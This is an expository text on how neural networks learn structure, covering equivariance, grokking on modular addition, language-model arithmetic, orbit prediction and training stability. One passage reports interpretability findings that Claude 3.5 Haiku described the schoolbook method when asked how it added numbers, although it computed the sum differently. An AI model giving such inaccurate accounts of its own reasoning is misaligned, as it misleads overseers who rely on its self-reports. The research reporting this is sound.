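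$$\Phi(gx)=g'\,\Phi(x)$$

where $g'$ is the corresponding change to the layer's values, such as a shift or a swap of units.

In the mirror-rule network, a designer can guarantee that reversing the string swaps the two hidden units by giving the second unit the first unit's weights in reverse order. This leaves six free weights instead of twelve. If the first unit's weights are 1, 2, 4, −4, −2, −1, the second unit's are −1, −2, −4, 4, 2, 1, which is the same list with the signs changed. Training found these same weights for the second unit in 1986, so the network had learned an equivariant layer that nobody had built in.

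### Training on transformed copies

Designers can also leave the architecture alone and add transformed copies of the training examples, such as shifted digits with the same labels. This is data augmentation. In the 1990s, Leen showed how it relates to adding a penalty to the loss. Suppose the transformation has a random size $\varepsilon$ with mean zero and small variance $\sigma^2$, and let $f_\varepsilon$ be the network's output for the transformed input. For a target $t$, the average squared error is approximately

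$$(t-f_0)^2+\sigma^2\left(\frac{df}{d\varepsilon}\right)^2-\sigma^2(t-f_0)\frac{d^2f}{d\varepsilon^2}$$

with both derivatives taken at $\varepsilon=0$. The last term disappears when the network fits the original example. What remains is a penalty on how quickly the output changes as the input is transformed, and the variance of the distortions sets its strength. This is close to the wording of the 1987 abstract, which proposed a preference for "approximately chosen symmetries". Weight sharing is stricter, because it makes asymmetric solutions impossible.

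The permutation argument gives another result about augmentation. Suppose that the training set contains the mirror image of every example, with the same label, and that each step of training uses the whole set. If $g$ is the mirror reflection, then $gS=S$, and the earlier equation becomes

$$\mathcal{A}(S)(gx)\overset{d}{=}\mathcal{A}(S)(x)$$

The average output of a fully connected network over random starts is therefore exactly the same for an image and its mirror image, even if neither was in the training data. A single network may still give different outputs for the two. Augmentation also constrains only the outputs, and a network can produce symmetric outputs without being symmetric internally, as some image-generating networks do.

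### Comparisons with more data

The value of built-in structure depends on how much data there is. In 1989, Martin and Pittman trained networks on digits from bank cheques and on hand-printed letters. With a large training set and enough capacity to fit it, error rates were typically 4 to 5%, and the arrangement and number of connections had little effect. They concluded that a large, representative training set might matter most. Solla's results came from much smaller training sets, so the two findings are compatible.

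*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2020) reported the same pattern at a much larger scale. It introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and has to learn how they are arranged. When trained on about 1.3 million images, the transformer was a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks, but with 14 million to 300 million images it matched or beat them. It also learned similar position labels for patches that were close together, so it recovered some of the image's layout from the data. Some structure was still built in, because each patch covers a small area of the image and the network processes all patches with the same weights.

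Built-in symmetry can remain useful even with more data. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), Brehmer and colleagues compared transformers on simulated collisions between rigid objects, where the laws of motion are the same in every direction. The equivariant transformer, which had this symmetry built in, learned from fewer examples, but an ordinary one caught up when it trained for long enough on rotated copies of the examples. With equal computation, though, the equivariant transformer did better at every level tested. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025), Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained networks to predict the forces between atoms. They found that the advantage can grow with scale, since the errors of equivariant networks fell faster than those of ordinary networks as data, computation and network size increased.

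These tasks have exact symmetries that come from physics, while those of photographs and handwriting are only approximate. Turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9, so a digit reader invariant to all rotations cannot tell the two apart. Augmentation with half turns would cause the same problem by giving identical images different labels, but designers can easily limit it to small tilts. Augmentation also requires extra training, since adding quarter turns and mirror images turns each example into eight. Equivariant layers avoid those copies, but someone has to identify the symmetry and design a layer for it. Learning the structure from ordinary examples requires no such knowledge, but it can take an enormous number of them, such as the ten million rows in Ingrosso and Goldt's experiment.

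## Regular solutions that people would not have chosen

The 1:2:4 weights that training found for the mirror rule follow a simple scheme that few people would have thought of. A solution is regular if a short description covers how all its parts work, and natural if people would tend to choose it themselves. The 1987 abstract does not distinguish the two. A network that does not find the solution people prefer may have found another regular one, or one with little regularity. Finding out which requires working out how the network computes its answers, and researchers have done this most completely for modular addition.

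### Addition by rotation

Modular addition with modulus $p$ means adding two numbers between 0 and $p-1$ and taking the remainder after dividing by $p$. A person would add the numbers and subtract $p$ if the total is $p$ or more.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small Transformer solves the task for $p=113$. It receives each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830. The network places the numbers around a circle and turns addition into rotation. For a whole number $k$, called the frequency, let $w=2\pi k/p$. The algorithm has four steps:

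1. Represent $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, the coordinates of a point on a circle, and do the same for $b$.
2. Combine them with $\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$ and the matching identity for the sine. This gives the point for $a+b$.
3. Give each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct remainder.
4. Add up the scores for several frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

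With $p=7$, the sum 3 + 6 leaves remainder 2. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart, so 3 is at 154.3° and 6 is at 308.6°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. The table shows the scores at all three frequencies.

| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
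| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers, so when the scores are summed, those for wrong answers tend to cancel while those for the correct answer add up. Using several frequencies matters more for larger moduli. With $p=113$ and a single frequency, the best wrong answer scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer.

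The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Scores of the form in step 3, using only these five frequencies, explained 95% of the variation in its output. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 each closely followed a single frequency.

This solution is highly regular, and also symmetric, since adding 1 to either input turns every circle by one step. With one input unit for each possible number, both this solution and a lookup table can use terms that combine one unit for $a$ with one for $b$. Neither needs more than order 2, so order does not distinguish them. But the solution is not local in any ordinary sense, because frequency 41 puts 0 and 1 about 131° apart on its circle.

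A person would probably keep the numbers in order around the circle, as on a clock face, but training doesn't favour that order. If $a+b=c$, then $41a+41b=41c$ (with remainders taken throughout), so multiplying every number by 41 only relabels the addition table. Frequency 41 on the original table is frequency 1 on the relabelled one. The two are equivalent for the network, just as it makes no difference to a fully connected network which pixels are neighbours.

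Which frequencies appear depends on chance. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer and small random starting weights. Each hidden unit starts with a mixture of all frequencies, which grow at different rates. One frequency's growth accelerates until it dominates the unit. This tends to be the frequency that starts out large and has well-aligned waves in the unit's incoming and outgoing weights.

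### Grokking and weight decay

Networks often memorise their training pairs long before they can answer new ones. Power and colleagues first reported this pattern, called grokking, in 2022. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the training pairs quickly reached 100%, but accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training set, when it rose to nearly 100%.

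The training procedure included weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Once the network has memorised the examples, the loss causes almost no further change. Weight decay still pushes the network towards the rotation method, which fits the same examples with smaller weights.

To follow the change, Nanda and colleagues took networks from different points in training and measured how well they did with only the five final frequencies, and how well they did without them. Training had three phases:

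| Passes through the training set | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | It came to rely on the five frequencies, although its loss on both old and new pairs stayed flat. |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised solution faded, and the loss on new pairs fell sharply. |

So the network had built most of the regular solution before its accuracy on new pairs improved. The sparse-parity networks that Barak and colleagues studied also made steady progress while their error stayed flat.

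*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) explains the slow pace with a linear model. Moving the weights in some directions does not change the predictions on the training examples, so only weight decay moves the network in those directions. With the settings in Nanda and colleagues' experiment, weight decay multiplies the weights' component in such a direction by 0.999 at each step, which halves it in about 693 steps. With a hundredth of the weight decay, halving it would take about 69,000 steps.

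*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tested different strengths of weight decay for $p=97$, with ten runs at each strength.

| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Average steps until they did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
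| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – |

Stronger decay led to the regular solution sooner within the useful range, but most or all runs failed outside it. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, meaning a pressure towards simpler or smaller solutions. The generalised delta rule of 1986 has no weight decay, so in this setting statement 3 describes the plain rule better than it describes later training procedures. The amount of data also mattered. With enough training pairs, the delay disappeared and the loss on training pairs and new pairs fell together.

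Weight decay is not always necessary for grokking, however. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) gives a model in which delayed generalisation can occur without it. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) attributes much of weight decay's benefit to preventing rounding errors and stopping the weights from scaling up endlessly once they classify the examples correctly. Grokking also doesn't require small weights as measured by the sum of their squares, the usual measure. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), a penalty on the weights' absolute values produced grokking on modular addition, and the sum of squared weights rose as the network generalised.

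The idea of two competing solutions has nevertheless led to successful predictions. Memorising more pairs takes larger weights, while the rotation method needs weights of about the same size however many pairs there are. With few enough pairs, memorising should therefore need smaller weights than rotation, and a network that has grokked should return to memorising if it continues training on a much smaller set. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Varma and colleagues confirmed this reversal, called ungrokking, in 2023. A network can thus lose a regular solution during further training even though that solution still fits every remaining example.

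### Why training favours waves

The maximum-margin result for linear classifiers has a counterpart here. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) studies the networks that give the correct answer the largest lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer when the total size of the weights is fixed. It proves that in every such network, each hidden unit uses a single frequency and every frequency appears in at least one unit.

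The small example shows why using more frequencies helps. The hidden units in the theorem square their input, so the output grows as the cube of the weights. The theorem also measures weight size by adding the cubes of the units' lengths, so each frequency contributes to the output in proportion to its share of a fixed total weight size. The correct answer leads by $1-0.62=0.38$ if frequency 1 gets the whole total, and by $3.5/3=1.17$ if the three frequencies get a third each.

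The theorem requires one hidden layer with at least $4(p-1)$ units, which is 448 for $p=113$. It also requires a training set containing every pair, so it compares implementations of a single function. Morwani and colleagues constructed an exact solution whose weights do not form simple waves, but its margin is smaller. When they trained networks for $p=71$ with weak regularisation, the weights matched the theorem's prediction.

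*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that a large margin does not explain how training first moves towards waves. It traces the waves to statistics of the training data, which determine the largest terms in the gradient. The theorem also does not explain why Nanda and colleagues' network used only five of the 56 available frequencies.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that networks use far fewer frequencies when they learn their own representation of each number or have more than one hidden layer. The number of frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four randomly chosen frequencies are enough for a modulus of $p=113$ to give at least an even chance that the correct answer's score exceeds every other answer's by more than a tenth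 of the correct answer's score. For a modulus of $113^2=12{,}769$, eight are enough. McCracken and colleagues do not know why the extra layer or learned representation changes what training finds.

### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can use the circle in more than one way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the method above the clock and described an alternative for $p=59$. The pizza method averages the points for $a$ and $b$, which usually gives a point inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, so the direction of that line identifies the answer. The score becomes

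$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The first factor is small when the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the average of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, even though their sums differ. Other circles can make up for a weak one. In the earlier example with $p=7$, the factor for 3 and 6 is only 0.22 at frequency 1, but it is 0.90 and 0.62 at the other two frequencies, so the correct answer has a total of 1.75, while the next-highest answer has 0.22.

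Zhong and colleagues found the pizza algorithm in a Transformer with constant attention, which gives every input the same weight. When they left only one circle in its representation of the numbers, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. The network got 32.8% of pairs right with one circle and 91.4% with three. In a Transformer with ordinary attention, the scores depended much less on the distance between the two inputs, as the clock formula predicts. That network got 100% of pairs right with three circles.

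McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one method, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem's way of identifying a number from several remainders. For example, if a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In a trained network, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to numbers that lie close together on its circle, and combining the frequencies leaves one answer. The theorem needs exact divisors, but the networks use approximate groups, so their method works even when $p$ is prime.

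Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further, arguing that trained networks do not use the clock at all. They analysed a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues, along with hundreds of their own. In the published network's first hidden layer, the units for one frequency formed the same flat disc that the pizza produces, with more than 99% of the variation in two dimensions. A different design, which keeps the two inputs separate until the first hidden layer, produced a torus, the surface of a ring. The disc is a flattened projection of this torus.

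This is strong evidence about the first hidden layer, but Zhong and colleagues based much of their distinction on the final scores, and two networks can start with the same representation and process it differently in later layers. In any case, both the clock algorithm, with its scrambled numbers, and the pizza algorithm follow a compact rule that people would be unlikely to choose.

### How language models add

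Language models learn arithmetic from text that also covers many other subjects. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. They built an approximate copy of the model from features, which are units that respond to recognisable patterns, and then tested their account by altering features in the original model.

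Researchers found that the model used two parallel paths to add the numbers. One combines their rough sizes to estimate a total near 92. The other combines their last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. When asked how it got the answer, however, the model described the method taught in schools, which adds 6 and 9 to get 15, carries the 1 and then adds the tens.

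So the model's explanation was an unreliable guide to its computation. One likely reason is that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but learned to calculate them separately during training. The mismatch does not mean the calculation was a narrow trick, since the feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in other contexts, including a journal citation where the year depended on the volume number.

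Two other groups gave more general accounts of arithmetic in language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that models represent a number as a helix, which combines a straight line for its size with circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They propose that the models add numbers by rotating these circles, as in the clock method. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, instead describe a "bag of heuristics", in which individual units detect simple patterns, such as a number within a certain range, and raise the scores of the matching answers.

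| Account | Models studied | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | One path for rough size and one for the last digit |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Rotation of circles with several periods |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Many simple patterns that vote for answers |

GPT-J and Pythia appear in both general accounts, so differences between models cannot fully explain why the accounts disagree. The accounts also overlap. A circle that repeats every 10 represents a number's last digit, and a straight line represents its rough size. A unit that responds to numbers ending in 6 therefore fits both accounts, because it is a simple heuristic and its response repeats every 10.

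The accounts differ on whether a single formula governs how the pieces combine. If one does, the method should work about equally well for all pairs of numbers in its range. If the model instead uses separate heuristics, errors should be more common for pairs that few heuristics cover. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the much stronger models of 2026 may add differently.

### Orbits without Newton's law

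With planetary orbits, both the good method and the deeper law are familiar. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law:

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant.

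They trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of positions. It predicted the next position almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 means that predictions explain all the variation). They then trained it further on examples of the true force to see whether it could quickly learn to predict force, but its predictions were poor.

Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not involve distance. The same search found the correct law when the predictor received the true masses, positions and velocities.

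This was a demanding test because the formula includes the planet's own mass, which barely affects its path around a much heavier sun and is therefore hard to infer from its positions. That could explain errors involving mass, but three of the five formulas left out distance, which can be inferred from the positions. In a broader test, Vafa and colleagues trained the network on 100 small sets of examples whose answers depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When the network generalized from these examples, it often treated very different physical states alike and similar ones differently.

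In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It succeeded only partly. The best linear estimate of the true coordinates from its representation had an $R^2$ of about 0.86.

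Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead. They added noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to cope with its own small errors. They simplified the task to a single planet, with 100 positions per orbit, and varied the number of past positions that the network could use. To see what the network represented, they tried to estimate physical quantities as weighted sums of its internal values.

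| Past positions available | Accuracy for the force ($R^2$) | Accuracy for the shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With a short context, the network represented Newton's force almost perfectly. With a long one, it represented the ellipse almost perfectly. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because the force changes the planet's velocity. If $\mathbf r_t$ is the position at step $t$ and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, the next position is approximately

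$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}-\frac{GM\,\mathbf r_t}{\lVert\mathbf r_t\rVert^3}\,(\Delta t)^2$$

where $M$ is the sun's mass. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1, with $GM=1$ and $\Delta t=0.2$, and goes from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). The formula puts it next at (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

These results come from a narrower test than the one by Vafa and colleagues. $GM$ was always 1, so the network could not learn how the force depends on mass. The measurements also show only that the force is easy to read from the network's internal values, not that the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues avoided this problem by testing what the network could learn next.

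### Unfamiliar algorithms and understanding

If understanding a task means giving correct answers to new cases, a network can understand it while using an algorithm that people find strange. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 30% of the pairs in a modular addition task, and it got nearly all the rest right using a method that few people would choose.

The orbit experiments show that using a familiar method is not good evidence of understanding either. Fitting an ellipse is a well-known human method, and the long-context networks that did so predicted future positions more accurately than the Newtonian ones because noise affected them less. Liu and colleagues still consider the Newtonian networks closer to understanding because, they speculate, a causal law should also work in unfamiliar situations.

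One can test this by giving a planet a sudden push halfway through its orbit. The Newtonian method would need only two new positions to predict the new orbit, while a method that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one for a long time. But if the force followed a different law, both methods would fail. To say whether a network has "understood" orbits, one must therefore first specify which changes its method should survive.

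An unfamiliar algorithm makes such tests harder to choose, because its weak points may be unfamiliar too. One of the circles that Zhong and colleagues isolated in their pizza network had frequency 17. Numbers that differ by 26 or 33 are almost opposite each other on that circle, so those pairs would be hardest for a network with only that circle. A person checking the network's arithmetic would have no obvious reason to try them.

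## What it means for training to hold a solution stable

Statement 4 is that training does not usually hold human-preferred solutions stable against perturbations. Denker and colleagues do not define "hold stable" in their abstract, but a natural reading is that training holds a solution stable if it brings the weights back after a small displacement. Whether this happens depends on the shape of the loss around the solution and on the learning rate.

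### What one training step does to a displacement

Suppose the weights $w^*$ fit the examples exactly, and something moves them to $w^*+\delta$. The gradient is zero at $w^*$, and for a small displacement $\delta$ it is approximately $H\delta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the slope for weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ changes. One step of gradient descent subtracts $\eta H\delta$, so the new displacement is

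$$\delta_{\text{new}}=(I-\eta H)\,\delta$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

The Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors. It multiplies a displacement along each one by the corresponding eigenvalue, which is the curvature $\lambda$ of the loss in that direction. Each training step therefore multiplies the displacement in that direction by $1-\eta\lambda$, which gives three cases.

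| Curvature | Factor per step | Effect on the displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and $2/\eta$ | Between −1 and 1 | It shrinks, and training restores the solution |
| 0 | 1 | It stays as it is |
| Above $2/\eta$ | Below −1 | It changes sign at every step and grows |

The curvature cannot be negative at an exact solution, because the loss cannot fall below zero. Researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness of the solution. If the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, almost any small displacement grows. If it equals $2/\eta$, a displacement along the direction of largest curvature changes sign at each step but keeps its size.

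### A network with two weights

A network with one input, one hidden unit and one output can show all three cases. The hidden unit multiplies an input of 1 by $w_1$, and the output unit multiplies the result by $w_2$. If the target is 1, the loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{2}(w_1w_2-1)^2$$

One weight would be enough for this task, so the second is spare. Every pair $(a,1/a)$ is an exact solution, and these pairs form a curved valley where the loss is zero. The Hessian on the valley floor is

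$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1/a^2&1\\1&a^2\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are $a^2+1/a^2$ across the valley and 0 along it. The curvature across the valley therefore depends on $a$, whereas it was the same everywhere in the earlier example with $w_1+w_2=1$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit on the curvature is 20.

| Solution | Curvature across the valley | Factor across | Factor along |
|---|---|---|---|
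| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.80 | 1 |
| (2, 0.5) | 4.25 | 0.58 | 1 |
| (4, 0.25) | 16.06 | −0.61 | 1 |
| (5, 0.2) | 25.04 | −1.50 | 1 |

If we move the weights from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1), one training step brings them to about (1.077, 1.077), and after ten steps each weight is within about 0.01 of 1. If we move them along the valley to (1.1, 0.909), the loss stays at zero and training leaves them there. Changing only the first weight, to give (1.1, 1), moves them partly across the valley and partly along it. Training undoes the movement across the valley but not the movement along it, so the weights end near (1.05, 0.95).

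The derivation applies only to small displacements. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) solves this loss for larger ones when the two weights are equal. At a learning rate of 0.1, this result implies that training reaches (1, 1) from any pair of equal weights between 0 and about 3.3. From a pair of small, equal negative weights, it reaches (−1, −1), which implements the same function with different weights.

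### Spare capacity creates neutral directions

The two-weight network has one neutral direction, in which the loss does not change. Larger networks have many more. With a squared error and an exact fit, the Hessian is

$$H=\sum_{p=1}^{n} g_p\,g_p^{\mathsf T}$$

where $g_p$ is the gradient of the network's output on example $p$. Each example contributes curvature in only one direction, so a network with one output and $n$ examples has curvature in at most $n$ directions. For the XOR network with nine adjustable parameters and four examples, that leaves at least five neutral directions, which matches the continuous family of exact solutions described earlier.

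This count does not depend on whether a person would have chosen the solution. With excess capacity, a symmetric implementation is therefore usually only neutrally stable, meaning that plain gradient descent leaves most of a random displacement in place. Statement 4 is right on the implementation reading, but it is also right about asymmetric implementations, so it is not evidence that training disfavours human solutions in particular.

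On the function reading, a neutral displacement matters only if it changes the network's outputs on unseen inputs, as when XOR turned into OR in the earlier example. In the two-weight network, these outputs never change because every point in the valley multiplies the input by 1.

Much of the later theory uses a weaker definition of stability. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) calls a solution linearly stable if, under the approximation used above, weights that start within a small distance of it also end up within that distance. A solution meets this definition exactly when its sharpness is at most $2/\eta$. The first three solutions in the table are therefore stable at a learning rate of 0.1, although training does not return the weights if they are moved from one solution towards another.

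Spare capacity also affects the points where training gets stuck before it fits the examples. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, studied two-layer ReLU networks learning to imitate a network of the same kind. Spare units changed which of these points were stable and made the best solutions easier to reach. This agrees with the XOR runs of 1986, in which training got stuck only in networks with two hidden units. Spare capacity can therefore make an exact solution easier to find without pushing training toward any particular one of its many implementations.

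### Weight decay can hold a symmetric solution in place

With weight decay, points that fit equally well can have different total losses. Suppose we add a penalty of $\frac{\mu}{2}(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ to the loss. Among the exact solutions with positive weights, (1, 1) has the smallest penalty. With $\mu=0.01$, the total loss has a minimum nearby, at about (0.995, 0.995), where the curvature along the valley is $2\mu=0.02$ instead of 0.

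Training now restores the symmetric implementation, but slowly. At a learning rate of 0.1, a displacement along the valley takes about 346 steps to halve, compared with about 3 steps for one across it. The fit also gets slightly worse, with an output of 0.99 instead of 1.

The penalty pushes weights toward small values, which happen to be symmetric in this network. It has no effect on a displacement that changes neither the outputs nor the sum of squared weights. For example, if two hidden units pass on their weighted sums unchanged, we can rotate the pair of hidden values and reverse the rotation in the outgoing weights. This gives a continuous family of implementations with the same penalty, so training with weight decay does not push the network toward any particular one.

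### Noise that moves the weights along the valley

Random noise can also remove the indifference. Suppose the target in the two-weight network is $1+\xi$, where $\xi$ is a new random number at each step with an average of zero. The error at each step is then $\rho=w_1w_2-1-\xi$. Measuring the imbalance between the weights by $\Delta=w_1^2-w_2^2$, one step of gradient descent gives exactly

$$\Delta_{\text{new}}=(1-\eta^2\rho^2)\,\Delta$$

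Because the square $\rho^2$ is positive whichever way the noise pushes, small errors shrink the imbalance even though they average out to zero, and the weights drift slowly towards (1, 1). With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the imbalance takes about 6,200 steps to halve near the balanced solution, by Hofmann's formula for small noise.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, describe the same process in larger networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from one or a few examples at each step. Noise rapidly shakes the weights across the valley, while the curvature keeps pulling them back. Because the curvature varies from place to place, the effects of this shaking do not quite cancel, which leaves a push along the valley towards flatter points, proportional to $\eta^2$. Nothing pulls the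 weights back along the valley, so these pushes add up over roughly $1/\eta^2$ steps.

An earlier theorem identifies where the drift can stop. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, considered training with random noise on the labels. They proved that an exact solution attracts nearby weights only if no exact solution close to it has a smaller value of

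$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\lVert g_p\rVert^2$$

where $g_p$ is again the gradient of the output on example $p$. For the two-weight network, this quantity is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, so the symmetric solution is attracting.

Noise can also change the function. Blanc and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on 12 points on a plane. Without label noise, five runs from different random starts all fitted the points but produced clearly different curves between them. With label noise, ten runs produced simple curves close to straight lines between neighbouring points. A solution that people prefer will survive this kind of training only if it is also flat enough compared with the exact solutions around it.

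The result of Blanc and colleagues describes only small movements near a solution. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended it to the longer path of training, and found that label noise acts like a penalty on sharp solutions. A direction with curvature $\lambda$ contributes

$$-\frac{1}{2\eta}\ln\left(1-\frac{\eta\lambda}{2}\right)$$

to this penalty. For small curvatures this is about $\lambda/4$, but it rises steeply near the stability limit. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 19, the penalty is about 15, while $\lambda/4$ is only 4.75.

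The drift continues only if the noise persists after the network fits the examples. Noise from choosing examples at random disappears at an exact fit, because every example then has a zero gradient. Damian and colleagues note that ordinary stochastic gradient descent stays at any exact solution where it starts. The networks of 1986 and 1987 learned logical tasks with error-free labels, so this kind of drift would have stopped once they fitted the examples exactly.

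### Training at the edge of stability

The upper limit of $2/\eta$ matters in practice because sharpness usually gets close to it during training, as Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They tracked the sharpness of networks trained by gradient descent, using the whole training set at each step. In one experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units each learned to classify 5,000 small colour photographs.

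The sharpness tended to rise while it was below the limit. With a learning rate of 0.01, it reached the limit of 200, and the weights began to swing back and forth in the sharpest direction. The swings grew until the loss jumped about 215 steps later. The loss still continued to fall after that, though unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at the limit or just above it.

Cohen and colleagues then cut the learning rate in another run, raising the limit from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new limit. In a convolutional network trained with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to more than 2,200. The learning rate therefore helps determine which implementations training can settle on. The group did not know why the sharpness rises. It rose less in shallow networks and on easy tasks, so the limit may have mattered less for the networks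 of 1987.

The two-weight network shows how training can cross the limit without diverging. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and training starts at (5, 0.202), very close to the unstable solution (5, 0.2). The product of the weights is initially only 0.01 too high, but the error changes sign and grows by about half at each step. After 16 steps the product reaches 5.1. These large errors reduce the imbalance $\Delta$ by the same equation as before, but without noise. That lowers the curvature, so the oscillations die out. The weights settle near (3.57, 0.28), where the curvature is about 12.8 and the network computes nearly the same function as it did at the start.

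*Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* (2025) proves a similar shift for shallow linear networks, where ordinary gradient descent reduces a quantity that would stay constant if the steps were infinitely small. In such simple models the final sharpness is often well below the limit, as it is here, but real networks tend to finish just below it. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022), Zhu, Wang and colleagues constructed a simple function that reproduces this behaviour and explained why it occurs.

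Large steps can even favour symmetry. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, studied networks with several parallel paths whose outputs add up. In one simulation there were two paths of 20 layers each, and together they had to produce a signal of strength 1. If the paths carry signals $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and each path spreads its signal evenly over its layers, the sharpness is

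$$20\left(\sigma_1^{1.9}+\sigma_2^{1.9}\right)$$

This is 20 if only one path is active and about 10.7 if the paths contribute equally. The solution with one active path is therefore stable only for learning rates below 0.1, while the equal split is stable up to about 0.19.

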